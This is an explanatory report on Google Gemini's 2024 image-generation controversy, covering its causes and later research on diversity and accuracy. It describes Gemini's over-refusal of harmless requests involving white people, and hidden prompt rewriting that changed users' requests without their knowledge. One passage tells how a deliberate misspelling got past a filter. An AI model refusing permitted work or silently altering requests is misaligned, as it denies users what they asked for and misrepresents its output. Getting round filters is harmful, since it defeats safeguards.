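# The Gemini image generation controversy of February 2024 and Google's pause

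## The images, the pause and Pichai's memo, February 2024

Gemini is Google's AI chatbot and a competitor of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In February 2024 users found that it drew popes, Vikings, American Founding Fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of historically inaccurate races or sexes, and that it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people on 22 February, three weeks after introducing the feature. Five days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of the responses were unacceptable.

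The chatbot was called Bard until 8 February 2024. In *Bard becomes Gemini*, Hsiao (2024), the Google vice president in charge of it, announced that it would take the name of the language models that produced its text. Its pictures came from a separate program, Imagen 2, a text-to-image model that produces a picture from a written description. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes the model as diffusion-based, meaning it starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges that fits the description. When a user typed a request, or prompt, the chatbot passed a description to Imagen 2 and displayed the resulting picture.

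Developers can steer such a system at several points. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before any user's request. In prompt rewriting, software changes or extends the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, often without showing the user, so "a doctor" may become "a South Asian woman who is a doctor". Albergotti (2024), in *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, counts all three among the controls that companies put on top of a trained model. Any of them can be a diversity intervention, a change meant to make generated people vary more in race, sex or other traits. Google's executives spoke of "tuning", a looser word that may also cover instructions and filters.

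### The launch

Google added image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024, the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). According to the main announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, Google offered the feature free, in English, in most countries. The safeguards listed there were limits on violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, filters against pictures of named people, and a digital watermark in every image; none concerned race or historical accuracy.

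Hetzner (2024), in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, puts the launch on 15 February, but Google wrote in its apology of 23 February that it was "three weeks ago", which fits 1 February. Some later papers name Imagen 3 as the model or 23 February as the date of the pause, whereas Google named Imagen 2 and gave the date as 22 February.

### Wrong depictions

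The dispute began with pictures of ordinary present-day people. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson describes how a former Google employee posted on X that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. The post showed prompts such as "generate a picture of a Swedish woman", and the results were overwhelmingly or exclusively people of colour. Right-wing accounts took up the criticism and asked Gemini for historical subjects instead.

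The fault was much easier to judge with historical subjects. A handful of invented portraits of "an American woman" has no single correct mix of races, as Robertson pointed out, whereas an all-white result for a German soldier of 1943 makes historical sense. The relevant measure is demographic factuality, which is how closely the race and sex of the people in an image match those of the real people in the event or role depicted.

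On 21 February the X account End Wokeness posted pictures of Founding Fathers, Vikings and popes, which Wolfe (2024) reproduced the next morning. A prompt for a portrait of a Founding Father of America appeared to produce four non-white men in colonial dress, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024): one Black, one Asian, one Native American in a headdress, and one with darker skin. The Vikings in Wired's *Google’s ‘Woke’ Image Generator Shows the Limitations of AI* (2024) were all Black. Wired also described a Black George Washington and an Apollo 11 crew that included a woman and a Black man. When the New York Post asked for a pope, Gemini produced images of a Southeast Asian woman and a Black man in vestments, according to The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?*.

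Asking for accuracy did not reliably help. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced the medieval British kings that had drawn complaints, which a user had requested as a "historically accurate depiction". *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reprinted a post by another user, who found that asking for more accurate Founding Fathers made them less accurate. Some complaints were unrelated to history, and Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) mentions images of gay couples produced in response to requests for straight ones.

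A user asked Gemini for a German soldier of 1943 and got a refusal, according to the New York Times report in Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. The user then wrote "Solidier" for "Soldier", and Gemini returned several people of colour in German uniform. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* explains that the user misspelled the word deliberately to get past the filter on Nazi images. The block on the correctly spelled request suggests that Google had foreseen trouble with Nazi-era subjects, but not images like these. The user, who posted as John L., supported diverse images in general and objected only that Google had not gone about them "in a nuanced way".

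Most of this evidence consists of screenshots, and the Associated Press (2024) could not independently verify the prompts behind the best-known ones. Journalists easily reproduced the error in their own tests, but not every time. Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on 21 February and got groups of almost exclusively white men. However, a request for a US senator from the 1800s produced what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, although the first woman in the Senate, who was white, served in 1922. Robertson objected that this picture erases a real history of discrimination. A colleague of Robertson's also got the soldiers, with the same fault, from the mobile app.

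Elon Musk, who owns X and an AI company, spread the images further, as did the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Both accused Google of building political bias into its product.

### Refusals

A separate complaint was that Gemini would not draw white people when users asked for them. This is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it wrongly treats the request as sensitive.

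In the most telling tests, users changed only the ethnicity in a prompt. Engadget reported that Gemini produced glamour shots of a couple when the prompt specified "Chinese", "Jewish" or "South African", but refused for "white", citing harmful stereotypes. The New York Times reported the same pattern with Chinese, Black and white couples. Gemini's stated reason in that case was that it could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", a rule that would also have excluded the Chinese and Black couples. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* collected further cases from X. Gemini drew a Black family but no white one, and Black and Hispanic scientists but no white scientist, even when the user tried "Caucasian" or "European" instead.

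Fox's own test is harder to interpret. Gemini declined a plain request for a picture of a white person, but it initially declined the same request for a Black person too. It then offered images celebrating the achievements of Black people and showed Maya Angelou and Barack Obama, among others. These were probably existing photographs rather than generated images, since Google had put filters on the image feature to block named people. The unequal treatment came next, when Gemini accepted requests to celebrate Native Americans and Asians but balked at the equivalent for white people.

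Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* reports that the magazine could not reproduce the refusals, and that some journalists had met refusals for Black and white people alike. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press that his work had largely found the opposite of "white erasure". That research is unlikely to have covered Gemini's three-week-old feature, so it bears more on image generators in general. The one-word comparisons remain good evidence that the gap existed, but none of these reports counts refusals over repeated tries, so its size is unknown.

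Gemini also refused requests in which race played no obvious part. Wired lists refusals to show Abraham Lincoln, Julius Caesar and Galileo, which the filter on named people may explain. On 23 February the Associated Press asked for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square and got none.

### Google's replies, 21 to 26 February

Jack Krawczyk, the senior director of product management for Gemini, responded on X on 21 February, acknowledging "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promising an immediate fix. He said Google designed its image generation to reflect a global user base and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog. Historical contexts had "more nuance to them", he wrote, and Google would tune the system further for those. He defended the aim, conceding only that it had been misapplied to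 history, and did not mention the refusals. A company statement the same day similarly said that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but was "missing the mark here".

Krawczyk also sent some critics screenshots of conversations in which Gemini had not made the errors, but this did little good. Wired reported that commentators dug up old posts in which Krawczyk had written about white privilege and systemic racism, and Krawczyk soon restricted access to the account.

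On the morning of Thursday 22 February, Google announced on X that it would "pause the image generation of people" and release an improved version soon. As Google worded it, the pause applied to images of people, whether historical or modern and of any race, but not to other subjects. Several outlets nevertheless described it as a halt to the whole image tool. When the Associated Press asked for pictures of people, or even just a big crowd, Gemini replied that Google was working to improve that ability and expected it to return soon. Popular Science wrote that Gemini would generate no images at all that morning, but the message it received mentioned only images of people. The chatbot's text features kept running.

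Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google's search engine and several other businesses, published a fuller apology on 23 February. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) called some of the images "inaccurate or even offensive" and said Google was sorry the feature had not worked well. Unlike Krawczyk, he treated the refusals as a separate fault. He wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. He attributed the trouble to tuning that ignored cases where showing a range of people made no sense, and to a model that had grown too cautious. He gave no date for the feature's return, promising only "extensive testing" first, and warned that Gemini might still produce embarrassing or offensive results. Ghosh found that disclaimer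 disappointing from a company with Google's data and experience.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, was less careful about dates. Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reports that Hassabis, speaking at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 26 February, hoped to have the feature back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes Hassabis at more length, describing the wide range of people in the images as a well-intended feature that Google had applied "too bluntly". Kleinman's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* quotes Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who thought it "a bit presumptuous" to promise a fix in a few weeks because there was no single answer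 to what the pictures should show. Luccioni was right about the timetable, as the feature stayed off for months.

### The text answers and the memo

By the time Hassabis spoke, critics had moved on to Gemini's written answers. Over the weekend of 24 and 25 February, screenshots spread of its reply when asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. The Wall Street Journal's *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024) quotes the reply as "difficult to say definitively". On the Sunday, the pollster Nate Silver posted Gemini's response to a question about who had harmed society more, Musk by "tweeting memes" or Hitler. BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock* prints the response, in which Gemini said that critics found Musk's tweets insensitive and harmful, noted that Hitler's actions had led to the deaths of millions, and left the verdict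 to each individual. Some reports say that Gemini equated the two men, but strictly speaking it declined to rank them. Kleinman adds that Gemini said it would never be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and that Jenner herself disagreed.

These answers are harder to check than the pictures, because Google was changing them within days. The Wall Street Journal could not reproduce the Stalin and Hitler exchanges on 26 February, but it tried them on Gemini Advanced, the paid version. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* found that Gemini now answered the Stalin question by stating directly that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths. Mowshowitz's *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), a long survey of the disputed answers, found that the Musk comparison had been fixed but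 some other lopsided replies remained. Google did not comment on the particular exchanges, but a spokeswoman repeated that Gemini was a "creativity and productivity tool" and might not always be reliable.

Pichai sent his memo to staff on the evening of Tuesday 27 February. Albergotti (2024) published the full text in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, and Google confirmed it. The memo addresses "problematic text and image responses", so it is broader than Raghavan's apology, which had dealt with pictures. Pichai was also blunter than Raghavan, who had written of inaccurate and offensive images. He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and that this was completely unacceptable. He did not name the group the bias was against, so Hetzner's summary, in which Pichai concedes open favouritism toward ethnic minorities, goes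 beyond the text.

Pichai reported that repairs had brought "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts", but gave no figures, and he promised to review what had happened. The memo then listed five kinds of action: "structural changes", revised product guidelines, a better launch process, "robust evals and red-teaming", and technical recommendations. Evals are standard tests of how a model behaves, and in red-teaming testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. Pichai did not explain any of the five, so "structural changes" could mean new reporting lines or a redesign of the product.

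Google had already reported extensive red-teaming of Imagen 2 before the memo, and Hsiao had reported the same for Gemini Advanced on 8 February. The published account of the Imagen 2 work focuses on violent, offensive and sexual content, and testers looking for such content have little reason to request a picture of a medieval king. If the testing missed requests like that, more red-teaming would help only if testers also tried ordinary requests with a known right answer. The memo does not discuss this.

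Pichai's memo does not give a cause for the failure or name a team responsible for it. In the closing paragraphs, he discusses Google's recent technical advances and urges staff to build on them. NPR reported a pledge to relaunch the service in the coming weeks, but the text that Albergotti published contains no such pledge. Pichai wrote only that Google would keep at it "for however long it takes", a day after Hassabis had spoken of a couple of weeks.

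## How the correction for bias worked and why it failed

Google's diversity intervention responded to a real fault in text-to-image models. These models learn from pictures and captions gathered largely from the web, and when a prompt doesn't specify a person's appearance, they tend to draw the same few types of people. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a finding that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director".

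Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues took a much broader sample in *Stable Bias* (2023). They asked DALL·E 2 and two versions of a rival model, Stable Diffusion, for photo portraits of people in 146 occupations, used a program to caption the pictures, and counted the captions that mentioned a man or a woman. For DALL·E 2, only 20% of those captions mentioned a woman, while US labour statistics put women's average share of the same occupations at 47%. The captioning program has its own biases, but a second program, which answered a question about each picture, gave almost the same share as the first.

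Filtering the training data can add to the skew that comes from the web. OpenAI found that removing explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data made the bias worse, apparently because so many of those pictures showed women. A company can try to repair the data and retrain the model, which is slow and expensive, or it can leave the model alone and change the prompts.

There is also a commercial reason to vary the people in the pictures. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* points out that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom they expect to see, so a varied set is more likely to include a picture that suits them.

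### What OpenAI had already tried

OpenAI chose to change the prompts. On 18 July 2022 it announced a technique that it applied "at the system level" when a DALL·E 2 prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI did not give the starting rate. The evaluation measured only diversity, so a racially mixed set of medieval kings would have scored well.

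The announcement did not explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio, a Twitter user, typed the prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". DALL·E 2 had apparently drawn hidden words at the end of the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022) that the company added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, weighted by the world's population.

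Complaints about accuracy began the same day. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, found the updated DALL·E 2 worse at following prompts, and that other users agreed. In *DALLE*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user pointed to pictures generated from the prompt "Mario as a real Italian man" in which the ethnicity seemed to have changed even though the prompt stated it. These reports are anecdotal, since none of the users measured accuracy before and after the change.

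It is also unclear how much the change achieved. Luccioni and colleagues tested three systems after the change, and DALL·E 2 still depicted the fewest women. They could access the model only through OpenAI's interface and could not tell whether the hidden rewriting was active there.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a more careful version of this correction. ChatGPT writes a fuller prompt for the image model, and adds traits such as race and gender only if the user's prompt is "ungrounded", meaning it leaves those details open. OpenAI conceded that rewriting could still change what a prompt meant. In one example, the rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a scene of tiny potato kings.

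OpenAI also compared several ways of rewriting prompts and scored how closely each produced the behaviour it wanted. The system scored 64.0 with tuned instructions to ChatGPT alone, and 77.1 when a second, fine-tuned language model rewrote the prompts again. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other. OpenAI launched with the instructions alone because the second model would have made the system slower and more complex. Google chose to use an extra model, if the reporting on Gemini is right.

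Even OpenAI's correction was crude. Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) and found that the words "a group of" seemed to trigger the correction. ChatGPT wrote a prompt specifying a diverse group when asked for "a group of rich people", but not when asked for "rich people". All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared white, male and young.

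### Gemini's reported pipeline

The most detailed account of Google's system comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article in the online publication Pirate Wires. Solana relies on unnamed employees and is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, so this is one opinionated outlet's account. It describes the following steps:

1. A user asks for a picture, and the chatbot recognises the message as an image request.
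2. The chatbot sends the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite prompts.
3. The smaller model turns the request into several detailed prompts, which name people of different races and sexes.
4. The system checks these prompts against safety rules on matters such as self-harm, children and real people.
5. The image model draws the pictures, the system checks them again, and the chatbot displays those that pass.

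Google reportedly trained the smaller model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of those numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the model calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 in total, so training adjusts one number for every 256 in the original.

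According to Solana, a third language model wrote the examples for this training while following Google's full diversity "preamble", a set of instructions several pages long. The small model could then imitate the results without being given the preamble with every request, which presumably saved time. However, it would have learned the policy only as far as the examples showed it. If they included many prompts for mechanics and few for kings, the model would have had few examples of when to leave a prompt unchanged. Solana does not describe the examples, so this is only a guess at where the fault arose.

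In Google's apology of 23 February, Raghavan acknowledged the tuning but did not mention a rewriting model, a preamble or a warning before launch.

There is some other evidence that users' prompts were rewritten. Ars Technica reported that a user on X had got Gemini to describe how it inserted terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary" into prompts, and judged the description consistent with how such systems work. Chatbots' descriptions of themselves can be false, so the pictures are probably better evidence. The four Founding Fathers, each apparently of a different non-white background, look very much like the product of several prompts, each with one added trait.

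### The missing condition

Solana's example is the request "show me an auto mechanic". The small model might turn it into requests for an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. Nothing is wrong with any of these, since mechanics can be of any race or sex and the user expressed no preference.

The same rule fails on the prompt "a 1943 German soldier". The prompt describes a person but doesn't state a race or sex, so the small model adds them, and the image model draws an Asian woman in a German uniform. The rule checks whether the user has stated a race or sex, but it also needed to check whether the rest of the prompt already implies one. A user who asks for a 1943 German soldier leaves out "white" because the date and the army make it unnecessary.

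Such a condition is harder to build than to state. Ars Technica suggested that Google could instruct the system not to insert diversity when a prompt involves a historical subject. That would cover popes and Vikings, but the problem also affects present-day scenes. Baum and Villasenor give the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should reflect the people who live in each city. Sometimes the context only partly determines who should appear, as with a present-day sports team that is mostly but not entirely white. The system would need some estimate of who is or was likely to be present, which a plain list of exceptions does not provide.

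A missing condition would also explain why the user who asked for a "historically accurate" medieval king still got the wrong pictures. Those words name no race or sex, so they would not have stopped the rewriting. It is harder to explain why Robertson, testing for The Verge, got almost exclusively white Founding Fathers on 21 February. The small model may not have rewritten every prompt in the same way, or Google may have already begun to patch it.

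### Why the refusals need a separate explanation

The missing condition explains the wrong depictions but not the over-refusal, which Raghavan treated as a separate failure and blamed on the model becoming too cautious.

A request for a white couple specifies race, so a rule for prompts that leave race open should not apply to it. If the small model rewrote the request anyway, the user would still get a picture, but of the wrong couple. A refusal requires some other part of the system to classify the request as harmful. Platformer attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting. That could be right only if the rewriting caused a safety check to reject the prompt, and Google has not described this happening.

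Greater caution does not fully explain the refusals either, since Gemini drew Chinese and Black couples and refused only white ones. Something in the instructions, training examples or filters must have treated "white" differently from other words for race or ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the caution developed "over time", but did not say what had changed or why it affected one group more than others. This is the largest gap in Google's explanation, because the unequal refusals were critics' strongest evidence of anti-white bias.

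### The dispute over causes

Bias in the training data is the earliest cause in the chain, and Luccioni and colleagues supply good evidence for it. It explains why Google wanted a correction, but it cannot by itself explain the pictures, since a model that draws too many white people would have drawn white Vikings. Those who stress the data argue that companies should repair it instead of masking its bias. Woolf told NBC News that retraining the whole model was the only real fix, and Platformer notes that Adobe paid photographers to shoot thousands of pictures for its own image generator. The Australian Academy of the Humanities, however, says that removing bias from models is more complicated than it seems. In the meantime, companies rewrite prompts, and the results depend partly on how well they do it.

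Albergotti considered the affair a fixable technical error. On this view, nobody at Google set out to draw a female pope, and the fault was in the controls on top of the model, not in the model itself. Ars Technica judged that OpenAI had mostly avoided such pictures by refining its instructions over time, which supports this view. Albergotti's account of the fault is probably right, but it doesn't explain why a company of Google's size released the feature in that state, which is what most of the dispute is about.

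The correction may have failed because Google rushed it. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI who was speculating from outside Google, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that the people at Google "probably weren't given resources" to do it properly in the time available. Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google and had returned to work on its AI, said in San Francisco that the company had "definitely messed up", which Brin thought was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*). In the same remarks, published on 4 March, Brin said Gemini should now be at least 80% better on the test cases that Google had covered. Pictures of people were still switched off, so users could check this only on Gemini's text answers.

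Nate Silver made the best objection to the testing explanation, in a post that Stratechery reproduces. He wrote that drawing groups such as Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case", and that the result was entirely predictable. If inadequate testing was the cause, the testers must have left out ordinary requests almost completely. That is possible, given that Google's published tests of Imagen 2 concentrated heavily on violent and sexual content.

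Margaret Mitchell, an author of *Stable Bias* who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, offered an explanation for that omission in an essay for Time. She rejected the complaint that Gemini suffered from too much ethics. She argued that developers should first list the foreseeable uses of a system, including misuse, and then work out what could go wrong in each. Historical pictures would have been on any such list. Google had foreseen one embarrassment, the over-representation of white people, and had applied a "one size fits all" remedy. Mitchell suspected that the employees best at anticipating uses had too little power, but called this a guess. She also had a personal stake in the argument, as a critic of the company that had fired her and a defender of her own field. Still, her description of the remedy closely fits the omission.

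Solana and Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, blamed Google's culture. Solana's main conclusion is that nobody was in charge. Employees described isolated teams and a fear of challenging established processes, and none could name a person responsible for the failure. Solana also offers some evidence for the popular version of the culture argument, that activists inside Google imposed their politics on the product. A person close to the safety system said that diversity took up "probably half of our engineering hours".

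Thompson had at first attributed the pictures to Google's fear of bad press. The text answers suggested something worse to him, because they seemed to share a political viewpoint, and he called for Pichai's removal. These answers are the best evidence for the cultural explanation, since no image-rewriting model was involved in producing them. Brin replied that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it. He said that ChatGPT or Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, would also give answers that seemed far left if people tested them deeply enough. Brin was not neutral and gave no data, but if rival companies' models lean the same way, the lean is weak evidence about Google in particular.

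Meta's image generator made similar errors. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) tested Imagine, the image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages, about a week after Google's pause. A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. The prompt "A group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women, and a request for professional American football players produced only women. Ars Technica had noticed signs of inserted diversity terms in the same tool in December 2023.

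Google and Meta had different staff and different models but made nearly the same mistake, and OpenAI had made a milder one before them. This counts heavily against a cause specific to Google, at least for the inaccurate depictions. It counts less against the idea that the industry shares a culture, and Thompson did write that tech companies broadly are sensitive to accusations of bias. It also doesn't settle what caused the refusals, because Axios found that Meta's Imagine blocked words such as "Nazi" and "slave" but did not report that it refused to draw white people while drawing others.

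Solana's most serious claim is that people warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team knew the system made even harmless results worse. If this is true, ignorance was not the main problem, and Brin's explanation looks incomplete. Haste could still explain the launch, because a team under pressure may release a product with a known fault. The claim also fits Solana's picture of a company where warnings had no effect and Mitchell's suspicion about who had power, although the two writers agree on little else. But the claim rests on unnamed sources, and Solana does not report who gave the warning, when, or whether it mentioned historical subjects, which matters because a general complaint about too much variety is easier to dismiss than a picture of a Black Nazi.

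Google could have seen the risk without an internal warning. Woolf's complaint about DALL·E 2 had been public since July 2022, and OpenAI had published its potato kings example four months before Gemini's image feature appeared.

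## The relaunch and later tests of diversity against accuracy

Gemini began generating images of people again about six months after the pause, rather than within the few weeks Hassabis had hoped for. Google announced the change on 28 August 2024, along with a new text-to-image model, Imagen 3, according to Android Authority's *Everyone can now try Google's most advanced image generator* (2024). Free users would also get Imagen 3, but not yet for images of people. Google reserved those for an early-access version, at first in English only, for Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers, according to its *New in Gemini*.

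Google still prohibited photorealistic images of identifiable people, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The rule on identifiable people may have blocked some of February's prompts, such as requests for a lifelike George Washington. Google seems to have loosened that rule later. In November 2025, PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* found few safeguards against recreating a real person's likeness with a newer Google model.

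Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) describes tests of the new model by a team separate from its developers. The team generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and sorted the people by apparent age, sex and skin tone. It measured skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale, which runs from light to dark. The three lightest tones made up 59% of the results, down from 71% for Imagen 2, while the two darkest rose from 0% to 0.3%. The share of apparent women rose from 30% to 36%. Imagen 3's results were therefore more varied, but most of the people were still light-skinned and most were men. The Imagen 2 figures support the February reports of prompt rewriting, since that model hardly ever drew dark-skinned people on its own.

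This time Google also tested Imagen 3 for historical errors. Testers checked whether the people pictured matched the group in the prompt, including groups defined by history or culture, which would cover popes and Vikings. Red-teamers tried to provoke "historical inaccuracies". Google wrote that the model "matched user expected behavior" in the testers' check, but gave no prompts, counts or failure rates. It also cautioned that products using the model might perform differently. If February's fault arose in the software between the chatbot and the image model, a good result for the image model alone is weak evidence that Google had fixed Gemini.

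### What became of Pichai's promises

The structural changes are the easiest to document of the five kinds of action in Pichai's memo. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people who build the models. Other responsibility teams had already moved to the central Trust and Safety team. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024) dates the announcement to 18 April. Pichai wrote that the moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level", which would address the complaint of employees who told Solana that nobody was in charge. However, he presented the whole reorganisation mainly as a way to work faster and did not mention Gemini's pictures.

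In October, Pichai (2024) announced a reorganization of the Gemini team in *The AI opportunity*. AI News reported that Hsiao's team, which made the chatbot, joined Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Putting the chatbot and its underlying models in one division is a plausible remedy for a fault that arose from the interaction between them, but Pichai's stated reasons were better feedback, faster deployment and more efficient training.

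There is less evidence that Google improved its launch process. In April Pichai said that Google was "standardizing launch requirements for AI-powered features" and spending more on red-teaming, but he did not say what the requirements were. The Imagen 3 report describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews each model before release, and further reviews for each product. Google described this approach as consistent with earlier releases, so the council is not clear evidence of a new rule.

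On the guidelines and technical recommendations, Google mentioned "clear product principles" and "technical improvements" in August, but the only principle it spelled out was that users remain in control. The reorganisation happened and testing came to include history, but there is only Google's word for the rest. Google did not explain February's failure or disclose whether Gemini still rewrites users' prompts in either the August announcement or the technical report.

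### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Outside researchers could not test Gemini's image generation of people while Google had it switched off. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 test cases, 600 on race and 156 on sex. Each case names a historical event and a role in it, and records which groups took part and which was the largest. A language model proposed the events and labelled them with the help of Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

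The researchers asked for pictures of the people in each role, with and without a diversity intervention. One intervention added the words "from diverse gender / racial groups" to the prompt. The other stated that anyone can fill the role, whatever their sex or race. A program then classified every face into one of seven racial groups and one of two sexes.

The two measures that matter most here are factual accuracy and diversity divergence. Factual accuracy is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. Diversity divergence is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in reality, divided by the number of possible groups. Suppose everyone at an event was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is right about five of the seven possible groups, so its accuracy is 71%, and its divergence is (3 − 1)/7, or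 29%. The accuracy score is lenient, because a plainly wrong picture can still be right about most groups.

Wan and colleagues report that the interventions raised divergence by 181.66% on average and lowered accuracy by 11.03%. The first figure matches the average of four relative increases in the published scores for DALL·E 3, and it can mislead because those increases vary widely. The two for race, the main subject of the Gemini dispute, are 50% and 63%. The two for sex are each above 300%, because DALL·E 3 started with a divergence of only 5.22% for sex. One row of the scores for sex is identical for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error, although the other intervention gave DALL·E 3 almost the same increase. The 11.03% must also be a relative change, since no accuracy score fell by as much as 11 percentage points.

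Their remedy is to look up the facts before drawing. A language model retrieves passages from Wikipedia about who took part in the event, works out the likely races or sexes, and adds them to the instructions for the image model. The results for race with DALL·E 3 were as follows:

| Instructions to DALL·E 3 | Accuracy on groups present | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.90% | 18.98% |
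| "From diverse groups" | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| "From diverse groups", with retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| "Anyone can fill this role" | 56.39% | 31.01% |
| "Anyone can fill this role", with retrieved facts | 69.46% | 14.40% |

With the retrieved facts, DALL·E 3 did better than it had with no intervention. Letting the language model rely on its memory instead of Wikipedia helped less, with accuracies of 66.09% and 60.89%. Even the best score leaves many errors, though some may come from the program that classified the faces. OpenAI's own software also rewrites prompts, so the results labeled as having no intervention may already include one, which could have lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy from the start. Every test case in DoFaiR names a historical event, so the benchmark does not test whether the remedy would alter a request for a present-day mechanic.

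### Too much diversity and too little

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested prompts that leave race and sex open together with prompts that imply one of them. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts: 20 open ones, such as "ceo" and "farmer", 20 that imply a sex, such as "pope" and "actress", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai" and "medieval european peasant". The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt and used an AI model to classify the people in them.

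They scored the results with two standard measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture, so low precision indicates too much diversity. Recall is the share of the groups that belong in the picture that the model shows, so low recall indicates too little. If a model draws popes of both sexes, its precision for sex is one half and its recall is perfect. If it draws only male chief executives, its precision is perfect and its recall is one half.

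Nearly all of the nine models had high precision, meaning they rarely added people who did not belong, but many had poor recall, meaning they showed too little diversity. Google's Imagen 3 was among those with too little diversity in this test, the opposite of Gemini's fault in February 2024. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, as it had the best recall but more often added people who did not belong.

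The researchers then tried several corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered pictures towards a random sex or race whatever the prompt said, which is close to what Gemini reportedly did, and it lowered precision. Another checked the context before rewriting the prompt. A language model completed a sentence several times about which sexes and races the face of, say, a pope could have, and the software used the majority answer to decide what to add to the prompt. This method scored highest on both precision and recall.

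That is good evidence that prompt rewriting itself was not the mistake. A language model can supply the condition that Gemini's rewriting apparently lacked, at least for short, well-known descriptions. But the sixty prompts, each a word or a phrase, are an easier test than the prompts millions of users type.

### Why one target cannot suit every prompt

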